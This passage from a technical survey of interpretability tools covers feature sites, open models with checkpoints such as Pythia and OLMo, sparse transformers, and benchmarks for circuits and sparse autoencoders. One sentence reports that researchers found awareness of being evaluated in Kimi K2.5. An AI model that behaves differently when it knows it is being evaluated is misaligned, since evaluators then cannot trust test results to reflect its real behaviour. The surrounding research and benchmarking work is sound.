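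The same update added ICA Lens, which looks for directions other than single neurons. Activations along a random direction tend to follow a bell curve, while a direction that responds only to certain words or topics gives many values near the middle and a few extreme ones. *ICA Lens* (2026) adapts independent component analysis, a statistical method older than language models, to search for such directions in activations. The project page recommends it as a first step before training a large SAE, and its directions still need labels and causal tests.

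### Depending on one site

As with OpenAI's Microscope, the main benefit of a single site is that everyone can refer to a feature by the same address and check its examples without a GPU. The site also publishes a common format for attribution graphs, and Goodfire and EleutherAI researchers have uploaded graphs made with other models. Since April 2026 it has hosted Neuronpedia's *Interpretability Explorer*, a map of tools, papers and replications that anyone can add to. The Explorer is still in beta.

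According to Neuronpedia, Decode Research maintains both the site and SAELens. The site also runs its experiments on its own interp-engine, so a fault or a loss of funding at Decode Research could affect the training, hosting and testing of features at once. The open code and downloadable data reduce this risk, since another group could run its own copy. However, links in published papers would still point to the original site, and a copy would need its own GPUs for steering and live tests.

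Unchecked labels are a more immediate problem, because they spread to other tools. Neuronpedia's attribution graphs show a feature's label when a visitor hovers over a node, so a wrong label can become part of someone's account of a circuit. A feature's label can also change while its address stays the same. A paper that relies on a feature should give the labelling method and model along with the address, and keep a copy of the examples used to interpret the feature.

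## Open models with published checkpoints and training data

The feature pages and attribution graphs described so far concern finished models, in which a researcher can find a circuit using only the weights. To see how the circuit formed, they also need checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved during training. To find out why it formed, they need the training text in the order the model read it, so that they can remove part of it and train again. They also need several training runs with different random seeds, because a mechanism that appears in only one run may be an accident of the starting weights. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) gives the example of a model trained on data about one disease, whose circuits are weak evidence about the disease unless they reappear when someone retrains the model with other seeds.

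Most popular open-weight models, including the Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with large public dictionaries, are released without their training text or intermediate checkpoints. Only a few model families provide both.

### Pythia

EleutherAI designed the Pythia models for research on training and scale. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) introduced eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The researchers trained each size twice, once on the Pile, a public collection of English text, and once on a copy with near-duplicates removed. EleutherAI later added models with 14 and 31 million parameters.

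Each model trained for 143,000 steps on about 2.1 million tokens per step, or 300 billion tokens in total. Each has 154 checkpoints: one from before training, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and one at every 1,000th step. Within each of the two sets, models of all sizes trained on the same text in the same order. A tool supplied with the models reconstructs each batch, so a researcher can open the checkpoint from step 50,000 and list exactly what text the model had trained on by then and what text came next.

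Pythia's layers differ from the ones described at the start of this report. The attention block and the MLP run in parallel on the same input:

$$x^{l+1} = x^{l} + \text{Attn}(x^{l}) + \text{MLP}(x^{l})$$

In GPT-2, an MLP can use the output of the attention block in its own layer. In Pythia, only later layers can use that output, so the same mechanism may span more layers.

Biderman and colleagues used the known data order to test how pronouns affect gender bias. Starting from saved checkpoints, they repeated the last 7% of training on the same text but replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones. On WinoBias, a test that pairs occupations with pronouns, stereotyped answers became less common in all four model sizes tested. The 6.9B model switched to favouring the less stereotyped pronoun. Since nothing else in the text had changed, the pronouns must have caused the difference.

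The checkpoints are too far apart to answer some questions. Induction heads, which help a model continue repeated sequences, form after roughly 2 to 5 billion tokens, and only two checkpoints, at steps 1,000 and 2,000, fall within that period. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) therefore trained a new copy of the 14M model and saved it every 100 steps. The new run used different hardware and a different ordering of the Pile, so it shows how induction heads form in a model of this kind but not exactly how they formed in the published one.

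### More seeds from PolyPythias

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, added nine new runs for each of five Pythia sizes, from 14M to 410M parameters. With the originals, that makes ten runs per size, and the 45 new runs add about 7,000 checkpoints. Each seed changes both the starting weights and the way the text is shuffled into batches, so a difference between two of these runs could come from either.

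The runs of each size reached similar accuracy but often disagreed on individual questions. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa settled at about 0.5. On four-option questions, where random guessers would agree 25% of the time, that corresponds to giving the same answer about 62% of the time.

Two of the ten 410M runs were outliers, with spikes in training loss and sudden drops in accuracy. A researcher who had only one of these runs might have mistaken the fault for a property of all 410M models.

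### Following circuits through training

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) looks for circuits for four simple tasks at all 154 checkpoints of Pythia models from 70M to 2.8B parameters. In one task, the prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and the correct continuation is "Mary". Another task is to complete a date range with a later year.

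Patching every connection at every checkpoint would have taken too long, so they ranked the connections with a gradient-based estimate. They then searched for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance when activations from a corrupted prompt replaced everything outside it. Finally, they scored the attention heads in each circuit for known behaviours, such as induction.

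Induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens of training in most of the models. Name-mover heads, which copy the correct name in the John and Mary task, appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens, during or just before the models learned the task. The 6.9B and 12B models learned the task at about the same pace as the 160M model.

Tigges and colleagues found that individual attention heads sometimes lost their role later in training while performance stayed the same. Other heads could take over, and the overall algorithm remained. A claim such as "head 5 in layer 8 moves the name" may therefore hold for only one checkpoint, even if the description of the algorithm holds for many.

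The extra seeds make it unlikely that one unusual batch triggered the change at a similar time in models of every size, even though those models all read the same batches in the same order. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) found that heads attending to the previous token, which induction heads rely on, appeared at roughly similar checkpoints in every seed of Pythia-14M, although each seed had its own batches.

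### Which training text produces induction heads

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, tested the role of the data directly. They worked with Pythia models of 14M to 160M parameters and estimated how much each training sample $z$ contributed to an attention head's score $f$, a measure of how strongly it behaves like an induction head:

$$I(z) = -\nabla L(z)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla f$$

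Here $\nabla L(z)$ is the gradient of the loss on the sample, taken only over the head's parameters, and $H$ describes the curvature of the loss. The product $-H^{-1}\nabla L(z)$ estimates how the parameters would move if the sample counted slightly more in training. If that movement is $(0.2, -0.1)$ and the gradient of the score is $(3, 1)$, the influence is $0.6 - 0.1 = 0.5$, so the sample strengthens the head. Computing this for the whole Pile would take too much computation, so Chen and colleagues computed it for every sample in the period when the heads form.

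They then retrained the models with Pythia's original settings, random seeds and data order. In some runs they ignored the gradients from the most influential samples, at most 10% of the total, and in others they inserted copies of those samples. Ignoring the gradients delayed or weakened the heads, and inserting copies made the heads form sooner. Doing the same with randomly chosen samples had almost no effect. The most influential samples were highly repetitive text, such as XML, LaTeX, database rows and a meaningless string that repeats "Aczg".

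The influential samples were spread evenly through the training text, which is further evidence against a single decisive batch. All the models ended with similar induction scores. The scores rose noticeably even when the researchers ignored a random 95% of the samples. So repetitive text affects how soon induction heads form, but the heads don't depend on any small set of samples.

Chen and colleagues also found that in-context learning, the ability to use examples from earlier in the prompt, improved or worsened along with the induction heads. They call this direct causal evidence that the heads support in-context learning. But removing repetitive text could also weaken other parts of the model that in-context learning uses. Switching off only the induction heads in the trained models would be a cleaner test.

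### Ai2's OLMo models

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle, publishes much stronger models with their training data. Ai2's *OLMo 2* describes models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters, trained on up to 6 trillion tokens. Olmo 3 followed in November 2025 with 7B and 32B models, including versions trained to reason step by step. According to Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, the release includes the full training data, code, intermediate checkpoints and training logs. Unlike Pythia, which has only base models, Olmo 3 also has data and checkpoints from the later stages of training, so researchers can study how a base model changes as it becomes a chat or reasoning model.

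The newest suite, Olmicro, came out on 30 November 2026. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* presents it as a modern successor to Pythia, whose largest model scores around chance on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| | Pythia | Olmicro |
|---|---|---|
| Sizes | 70M to 12B at first release | 275M, 450M, 810M, 1.4B and 2.7B |
| Training tokens | 300 billion for every size | 0.6 to 5.3 trillion, depending on size |
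| Checkpoints | 154 per model | 1,707 in total |
| Longest input | 2,048 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
| Layers | All have attention | 20% have full attention, 80% are recurrent |

Olmicro's recurrent layers carry information forward in a running state instead of attending to earlier tokens, so they have no ordinary attention weights to inspect. A researcher looking for induction heads can search only a fifth of the model's layers and could miss copying done in the others. Comparing model sizes is also harder than in Pythia, because the larger Olmicro models train on more text. However, pretraining the smallest one takes only about a day on a machine with eight Nvidia B300 GPUs, so a university group with such a machine could train extra seeds or save more checkpoints itself.

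### Searching the training text with OLMoTrace

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that finds passages in a model's answer that appear word for word in its training data. For OLMo 2 32B, it searches 3.2 billion documents totaling 4.6 trillion tokens.

OLMoTrace matches a model's answer to its training text using an index that lists every position in that text, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. To look up a phrase, it checks the middle of the list, discards the half that can't contain the phrase, and repeats. Searching 4.6 trillion entries takes about 42 steps. OLMoTrace does this from every token in the answer to find the longest match starting there, then drops matches contained in longer ones. It keeps the matches made up of the least common words, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer, and shows up to ten documents for each. For answers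 averaging 458 tokens, the search took 4.5 seconds.

In one example, the model solved a competition problem using a line that calculates $\binom{10}{4} = 210$. The same line appears in its post-training data, so anyone looking for an arithmetic circuit behind that answer should first check whether the model memorised the line.

Liu and colleagues warn that a match in OLMoTrace doesn't show that the document caused the output. The tool also misses reworded text. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that it worked poorly on code passages longer than 15 tokens when the variables had been renamed, because each new name interrupts the match. OLMoTrace can suggest which documents to investigate, but showing that they influenced the model requires retraining, as in the induction head study.

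### Models built to be studied

Some researchers train models that are simple enough to analyse in full. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues trained attention-only transformers with one or two layers. Without MLPs, and with the attention weights held fixed, these models are linear, so their output is a sum of contributions from separate paths through the heads. They found induction heads only in the two-layer models, because an induction head needs information from a head in an earlier layer.

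Eldan and Li's *TinyStories* (2023) showed that very small models can produce coherent English if they are trained on short stories with a child's vocabulary. The one-layer model in SAELens's training example, described earlier, was trained on stories of this kind. Other researchers plant a known mechanism in a model, mainly to test interpretability methods.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained models at OpenAI on Python code. After each training step, they set most of the weights in every matrix to zero, keeping only the largest. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has only a few connections to trace.

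They wrote 20 tasks with two possible answers each, then for each task removed as much of the model as they could while keeping the task loss at a set level. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same pretraining loss. The circuit for closing a string with the right quotation mark has nine connections. One neuron in the first MLP detects any opening quote, and another is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening quote and copies the second to the end of the string, where it determines the answer.

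Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far. Two open brackets in ten tokens and one in five both give an average of 0.2. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would close a long nested list incorrectly, and it did. Long nested lists also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability.

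OpenAI released the weights, circuits and code, and Neuronpedia added a visualiser in April 2026, although Lin and colleagues cautioned that this work had not yet been fully validated. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained one at a time, far more than in ordinary models. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to match the most capable models.

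### What carries over to larger models

All these models are far weaker than current ones, so a mechanism found in them might not exist in the systems people use. The evidence that mechanisms carry over is strongest for simple copying and attention patterns. Tigges and colleagues found similar algorithms in models that differ in size by a factor of 40, though the circuits in larger models had more components. But they chose tasks that even small models can do, and all the models came from one family.

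van der Wal and colleagues trained probes for seven properties of language, such as parts of speech, and found that the results changed over training in nearly the same way at every size, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.99. That is weaker evidence than it looks. Curves that rise early in training and then level off will correlate strongly even if the models work differently inside.

Gao and colleagues tested more directly whether sparse and ordinary models work alike. They trained a sparse model to match the computations of an already trained four-layer ordinary model, along with small networks that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and applied the translated change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should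 end in a colon, had a smaller effect. Both models were small, so the experiment doesn't show that large models use the same circuits.

Other behaviour is missing from small models. Biderman and colleagues found that accuracy on certain questions began to depend on how often the relevant terms appeared in the training text, but only in models with at least 2.8 billion parameters and only after 65,000 training steps. A study limited to the 410M model would have missed this. In a more extreme case, researchers found awareness of being evaluated in Kimi K2.5 but not in smaller models.

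Pythia and the sparse models are therefore good for studying how induction or name copying develops, and a researcher can then look for the same mechanism in a larger model's final weights. Olmo 3 32B is a better choice for studying reasoning or the effects of chat training, although Wolfe notes in *Olmo 3 and the Open LLM Renaissance* that it too lags behind the best models. Retraining experiments are still hard at that size. Even with OLMo 2 models of 1 and 7 billion parameters, Chen and colleagues found that retraining cost too much, so they could only inspect the samples their influence method ranked highest.

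## Shared benchmarks for interpretability methods

Someone who proposes a new method for finding circuits or features has to show that it beats the existing ones. This is hard because nobody knows the true mechanism of a trained language model. Some benchmarks plant a known mechanism in a model and check whether a method finds it. Others intervene in a real model and check whether the output changes as the proposed explanation predicts. A third kind measures how useful a method is for practical tasks such as steering.

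### Planted circuits

Tracr (Lindner et al., 2023) compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer. For example, a program might compute, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". In the compiled model, one component marks every "x" with a 1 and every other token with a 0. A later attention head averages these marks by attending equally to all the tokens so far. For the input "a x b x", the outputs are 0, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. Researchers know which components implement the program, so they can check whether a circuit-finding method returns the right ones. But the model was not trained, so its weights are much tidier than GPT-2's, and a method that works on it may fail on a trained model.

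Gupta and colleagues (2024) built InterpBench by training transformers to contain a chosen circuit. During training, they swapped activations between prompts and required that a swap inside the circuit change the output as the circuit's design predicts, and that a swap anywhere else leave it unchanged. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten of these models by keeping only the planted circuit and replacing everything else with activations from other prompts. The models still gave 97% to 100% of their original answers. InterpBench's main weakness is that people wrote the circuits by hand, which keeps the tasks relatively simple, as *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) points out.

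### Planted features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, test sparse autoencoders without a language model. Their software generates artificial activations in a space of 768 dimensions, each by adding up about 34 of 16,384 known feature directions. Two thirds of the features form trees, in which a feature like "golden retriever" can be active only if its parent, "dog", is active too.

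One of the benchmark's scores treats each SAE feature as a detector for the true feature it matches best. Suppose the true feature is active in 100 samples, and the SAE feature is active in 110, including 90 of those 100. Its precision is 90/110 and its recall is 90/100. The F1 score combines the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 90}{110 + 100} = 0.86$$

The best SAEs in the test, which used Matryoshka training, reached about 0.88. Logistic regression probes, trained with the correct answers, reached 0.974 on the same activations. Every concept in the test is a direction by construction. This rules out an explanation that defenders of SAEs sometimes give for poor results, that language models don't store concepts as simple directions. However, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave the SAEs only 4,096 features for 16,384 directions, which makes them more likely to mix several directions into one feature.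 They defend this choice by arguing that SAEs for real models are also too small.

The benchmark also shows that reconstruction error is a poor guide to feature quality. Matching pursuit SAEs, which pick features one at a time and subtract each before choosing the next, had the best reconstructions but learned poor features. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the same features into fewer dimensions, these SAEs reconstructed the activations better, but the features they learned got worse.

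Training one SAE on the benchmark takes 15 to 20 minutes on a single H100. Lin and colleagues mention that Chanin has had Claude autonomously try to improve SAEs, using the benchmark to measure progress.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used SynthSAEBench with its own training settings and got a different ranking from Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's. TopK, which was missing from their comparison, recovered the true directions best, with an average cosine similarity of 0.83 when 100 features were active. Matryoshka SAEs came last, at 0.38. The two papers also used different scores, so knowing the true directions isn't enough to determine which type of SAE is best. The synthetic data may also lack properties of real activations that nobody has thought to include.

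### MIB's circuit scores

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) mostly uses real models: GPT-2 Small, Qwen 2.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Its circuit track tests how well methods find the connections, or edges, that a model needs for four tasks. These are the John and Mary task described earlier, addition and subtraction, multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, and school science questions from the ARC dataset. Researchers submit their circuits to a public leaderboard, which scores them on hidden prompts.

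To score a circuit $C$, MIB keeps its edges and replaces the signals on all the others with activations from a counterfactual prompt, usually one with a different answer. It then measures the logit difference $m$ between the two answers and compares it with the full model $N$ and with the empty circuit $\varnothing$, in which everything is replaced:

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

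This is the faithfulness of the circuit. A method could look good simply by choosing a favourable circuit size, so MIB measures faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. Here is an invented example with fewer sizes:

| Edges kept | Logit difference | Faithfulness | Distance from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −3.0 | 0 | 1 |
| 10% | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 20% | 5.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
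| 50% | 6.6 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| All | 5.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

The first score, CPR, is the area under the faithfulness curve. Between each pair of sizes, one multiplies the width of the gap by the average of the two values:

$$\text{CPR} = 0.1(0.25) + 0.1(0.75) + 0.3(1.1) + 0.5(1.1) = 0.98$$

The second score, CMD, is the area between the curve and 1, and lower is better:

$$\text{CMD} = 0.1(0.75) + 0.1(0.25) + 0.3(0.1) + 0.5(0.1) = 0.18$$

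At 50% the circuit does better than the full model, perhaps because it leaves out heads that push the output towards the wrong answer. If its faithfulness at 50% were exactly 1, CPR would fall to 0.90, which is worse, and CMD would fall to 0.10, which is better. CPR therefore suits researchers who want to find the components that help with a task, and CMD suits those who want to explain everything the model does, including its mistakes.

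Both scores depend mostly on large circuits. Circuits with up to 10% of the edges, the ones a person might be able to understand, cover only a tenth of the horizontal axis.

The results below, from Mueller and colleagues, include a model with a planted circuit for the John and Mary task. That model's score is the probability that a random edge from the true circuit ranks above a random edge from outside it, so higher is better. The other columns show CMD.

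| Method | Planted circuit | GPT-2, names | Qwen, names | Llama, hard ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Patching every edge | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | – |
| Gradient estimate (EAP), average values | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| EAP, counterfactual values | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.37 |

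The EAP-IG methods average the gradient over several steps between the two prompts, which makes the estimate less local. EAP-IG-inputs was the best method overall on real models. Patching every edge was the best on GPT-2 but ranked the planted circuit's edges worse than random scores did. Mueller and colleagues suggest that this may be because they only had time to run it on fewer examples. Patching also tests each edge alone, which may not predict what happens when many edges change together.

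The planted circuit also gives a reason to doubt CMD. EAP with average values found the planted edges more accurately than EAP-IG-inputs did, yet its faithfulness score on GPT-2 was much worse, with a CMD about ten times as high. This comparison uses only one planted circuit.

Later entries improved on these results. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a workshop competition that used MIB. One team averaged the scores of four methods and raised CPR on GPT-2's names task to 2.43, from 1.85 for EAP-IG-inputs. This means its circuits gained, on average, 2.4 times as much logit difference as the full model. Circuits with an average that high cannot also have a CMD near zero, so the team's CMD of 0.03 on this task must come from different circuits. Another team discarded edges whose estimated effect switched between helpful and harmful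 in different samples of the data. It had some of the best CMD scores, but on Llama's multiple-choice task its CMD was 0.45, compared with 0.14 for EAP-IG-inputs. Arad and colleagues found no clear winner, and they did not compare how much computation the methods needed.

### How circuit scores depend on the test

Miller and colleagues showed in 2024 that a circuit's measured faithfulness depends on whether researchers replace the activations outside it with zeros, averages or values from another prompt. The choice of prompt also matters. Mueller and colleagues explain that if the counterfactual prompt for the John and Mary task replaces a name with a random one, the task becomes choosing the correct name over a random name. The circuit for making that choice may differ from the circuit for producing the correct name in general.

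MIB makes entries comparable by fixing these choices, but this favours methods based on the same choices. EAP did much better on GPT-2 with counterfactual values than with averages. Mueller and colleagues expected this because MIB's test uses counterfactual values.

Geng and colleagues tested whether the more faithful of two circuits of the same size is also the better one. They measured faithfulness by how closely a circuit's output probabilities matched the full model's. They judged which circuit was better by counting how often each gave the same answer as the full model on new prompts, except on one task, where they counted correct answers. The tests used ten InterpBench models and four tasks for which researchers had already found circuits in pretrained language models.

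The comparison on the four pretrained-model tasks used circuits found by four automatic methods. Even when the replacement values were ordinary activations from other prompts, the worse circuit scored better on faithfulness in 13% to 24% of pairs, depending on the method. The choice of replacement values made a large difference. In one experiment with hand-edited circuits for comparing years, the error rate was 4% with activations from other prompts and 53% with zeros.

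Geng and colleagues argue that replacing signals outside a circuit also changes the inputs to the components inside it. A circuit may then score well because it tolerates the replacements, even if it is a worse account of how the model normally works. To test this, they restored some of the original signals outside the circuits for 100 pairs of circuits that were ranked wrongly by faithfulness on two sets of prompts. They tried up to 50 sets of signals for each pair and found one that reversed the ranking for 96 pairs. This shows that a suitable restoration usually exists, but not that most restorations would work.

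Many of the ranking errors are small. With ordinary replacements on the four pretrained-model tasks, faithfulness ranked 2,879 pairs of hand-edited circuits wrongly, but the higher-ranked circuit was worse by five percentage points or more in only 333 of them. The median difference was one point, on a test of 100 prompts. When zeros were used as replacements, the median was 14 points. A small gap in faithfulness is therefore weak evidence that one circuit is better than the other, and using zeros is especially risky.

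The measure of which circuit is better also has limits, because it too relies on replaced activations and compares answers instead of internal steps. Two circuits could give the same answers in different ways. The experiment therefore shows that faithfulness can fail a basic test of recovering the mechanism, but passing that test would not prove that a method had recovered it.

### Locating one variable with RAVEL and MIB

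Huang and colleagues' RAVEL (2024) tests whether a method can isolate one fact about something from the others. For example, a researcher might copy the features a method identifies as encoding the continent from a run about Tokyo into a run about Paris. The model should then complete "Paris is on the continent of" with "Asia" but still answer that people in Paris speak French. Copying the whole activation fails this test because it changes both answers.

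MIB's second track includes RAVEL's questions about the continent, country and language of cities, and applies the same idea to other tasks. For addition, the researcher proposes a variable that records whether to carry a one. If the prompt is 17 + 25 and the carry comes from 30 + 47, which has none, the model should answer 32. The score is the percentage of swaps that produce the predicted answer. These are the scores for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over its layers:

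| What the method swaps | Continent of a city | Position of the right choice | Carry in addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | 53 | 46 | 35 |
| Selected SAE features | 64 | 58 | 38 |
| Selected neurons | 68 | 66 | 47 |
| Directions trained for the task (DAS) | 75 | 77 | 54 |

"Neurons" here means the individual numbers in an activation. Distributed alignment search (DAS) has an advantage because it learns its directions from examples of the variable. The comparison between SAE features and neurons is fairer because MIB uses labelled examples only to choose which features or neurons to swap. Mueller and colleagues conclude that SAE features, taken from Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, are no better than neurons for this purpose. The gap was smaller on Gemma 2 2B, where SAE features scored 64 for continents and neurons scored 66.

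A low score may also mean that the model doesn't use the proposed variable. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge this for the carry, since a model can add numbers in other ways. The same may apply to RAVEL, because a city's country determines its continent and a model may have little reason to store the two separately.

In the 2025 competition, one team added non-linear functions to DAS and raised the continent score on Llama from 75 to 84. Arad and colleagues warn that very flexible functions can find almost any variable, even one the model doesn't have. The higher score may therefore partly reflect what the added functions learned. The simpler of the team's two methods did about as well as the more flexible one, which slightly eases this concern.

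### SAEBench and the noise in its scores

SAEBench, which Karvonen and colleagues released in 2025, is the standard set of tests for comparing SAEs. It includes sparse probing (predicting a property of a text from a few features) and label scoring, which earlier sections described. Another test, spurious correlation removal, starts with a classifier trained on biased data, such as data in which all the doctors are men. It then switches off the features most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. Targeted probe perturbation might switch off the features for one profession and check that classifiers for other professions still work. SAEBench also includes a version of RAVEL.

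According to Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's summary of the SAEBench results, Matryoshka SAEs did well despite poor reconstruction. But in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), Chanin, a co-author of SAEBench, found serious faults in two of the tests.

The audit first ran each test five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE, changing only the random seed. From the spread, Chanin calculated how far apart two SAEs' scores must be before a single run of each can tell them apart:

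| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction from five features, 113 datasets | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Automated labels | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 500 features | 0.351 | 0.086 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 features | 0.094 | 0.083 |

In the last row, the smallest reliable difference is almost as large as the score itself. With 500 features switched off, scores on the last two tests also got worse as SAEs trained for longer. On SynthSAEBench, Chanin built a perfect SAE from the true features, and spurious correlation removal ranked it below 11 of 35 trained SAEs. He recommends that researchers stop using both tests.

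The other tests did better but were often unreliable at detecting the small differences that researchers usually want to measure. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE with three seeds each. Only seven of 34 measures reliably distinguished the variants, and four of those measured reconstruction. The most reliable of the others was prediction from a few features using 113 datasets. SAEBench added this version later, alongside its original version with five datasets. Chanin trained all the SAEs for this comparison on one layer of Gemma 2 2B, so the results could differ on other layers or models.

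A sparse autoencoder (SAE) may also score well without learning anything. According to Chanin, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* found that random features match trained SAEs on label scores, prediction from a few features and causal editing. That paper recommends training three baselines with partly frozen weights alongside any new type of SAE.

### AxBench and the case against SAE steering

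*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares interpretability methods with the simplest alternatives. It covers two layers in each of the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, with 500 concepts per layer taken from Neuronpedia's labels for SAE features. Each method has to detect whether a text contains a concept and make the model write about that concept. Methods that need labelled data get 144 examples per concept, half of them written by GPT-4o mini to include the concept.

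A language model rated each steered answer from 0 to 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean, which punishes failure on any of the three. An answer with ratings of 1, 2 and 2 scores

$$\frac{3}{1/1 + 1/2 + 1/2} = 1.5$$

and a fluent, helpful answer that ignores the concept scores zero.

| Method | Detection (up to 1) | Steering (up to 2) |
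|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA finetuning | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, the team's own method | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen from labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

The difference of averages subtracts the mean activation on texts without the concept from the mean on texts with it, and it beat SAEs on both tasks. Even a classifier that used only word counts and none of the model's internals detected concepts far better than the SAE features chosen by label.

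Wu and colleagues attribute the gap partly to feature labels, which often describe single tokens and miss broader ideas. Their results support this for detection, where choosing features from examples instead of labels closed most of the gap. The same change did not improve steering, so a feature that reliably detects a concept may be a poor way to produce it.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) reply in *Steering LLMs?* that SAEs can steer much better than this. They matched features to the tags users had put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and favoured features with a measurable effect on the model's output. On some Stack Exchange forums, steering Gemma 2 9B with these features worked about as well as LoRA did in AxBench, though prompting was still better.

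The reply shows that some SAE features steer well, but it doesn't overturn AxBench's ranking. Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches from each forum, whereas AxBench sampled concepts from the whole list of labels. Their concepts were also simpler, and prompting also did better on them. Jørgensen and Hansen say AxBench used one steering strength for all features while they tuned it for each, but Wu and colleagues describe choosing it separately for every concept. A fairer test would run both ways of choosing features on the same concepts. It would also need a better judge, since Jørgensen and Hansen found answers that clearly matched a feature's label but got a concept rating of zero.

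## Errors, numerical accuracy and reproducibility

The scores in these benchmarks are reliable only if the code that produces them is correct. Many programming mistakes stop a program with an error message, but mistakes in interpretability code often don't, because the code mostly does arithmetic on arrays of numbers and the wrong array often has a compatible shape. The run then finishes normally and gives a plausible but wrong result.

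### Wrong model code and wrong input

A reimplementation can leave out or change a step of the original model. Larson called any such divergence in the older TransformerLens "a latent source of bugs". TransformerLens' *Debugging Numerical Divergence*, a guide for people who add models, ranks the usual causes by frequency, starting with a wrong setting for rotary position embeddings, which many current models use to encode word order. Other causes include failing to apply soft caps to the logits and, in Gemma, failing to rescale the embeddings.

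A missing soft cap is hard to notice. Gemma 2 replaces each logit $z$ with $30\tanh(z/30)$, which lies between −30 and 30. If the raw logits for "Paris" and "Rome" are 30 and 20, the cap turns them into about 22.8 and 17.5, so the difference shrinks from 10 to about 5.4. Code without the cap still ranks Paris first, so its top answers look right, but the logit difference it computes is nearly twice the true one.

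A correct model can also receive the wrong input. If the start-of-text token is missing, attention heads that normally focus on it attend to an ordinary word instead, and activations can change throughout the prompt. TransformerLens's guide for contributors says that when a model passes the numerical comparison but writes poor text, the cause is usually a tokenizer setting, such as whether to add a start token. These settings vary between models with the same architecture, so the guide warns against copying them from a related model. TransformerLens also had to correct its start-token handling for models such as T5, whose tokenizers have no such token, to support version 5 of Hugging Face's transformers library. The guide doesn't measure how much a missing token changes results, but researchers can test this on their own model by running the same prompts with and without the token.

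### Rounding error in 16-bit arithmetic

Large models usually run with 16 bits per number, often in a format called bfloat16, which keeps only eight significant binary digits. Between 256 and 512, it can represent only even numbers. The result of adding 256, 1 and 1 therefore depends on the order:

$$(256 + 1) + 1 \to 256 + 1 \to 256, \qquad 256 + (1 + 1) \to 256 + 2 \to 258$$

In bfloat16, (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256, while 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258. In the first sum, 257 lies halfway between two available numbers, 256 and 258, and the standard rule rounds it to 256, so both ones are lost. GPUs usually keep more digits within a single matrix multiplication, but the program still rounds when it stores the result, for example after each addition to the residual stream. Changing the batch size or the number of GPUs can change the order of the additions, so the same prompt can give slightly different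 activations.

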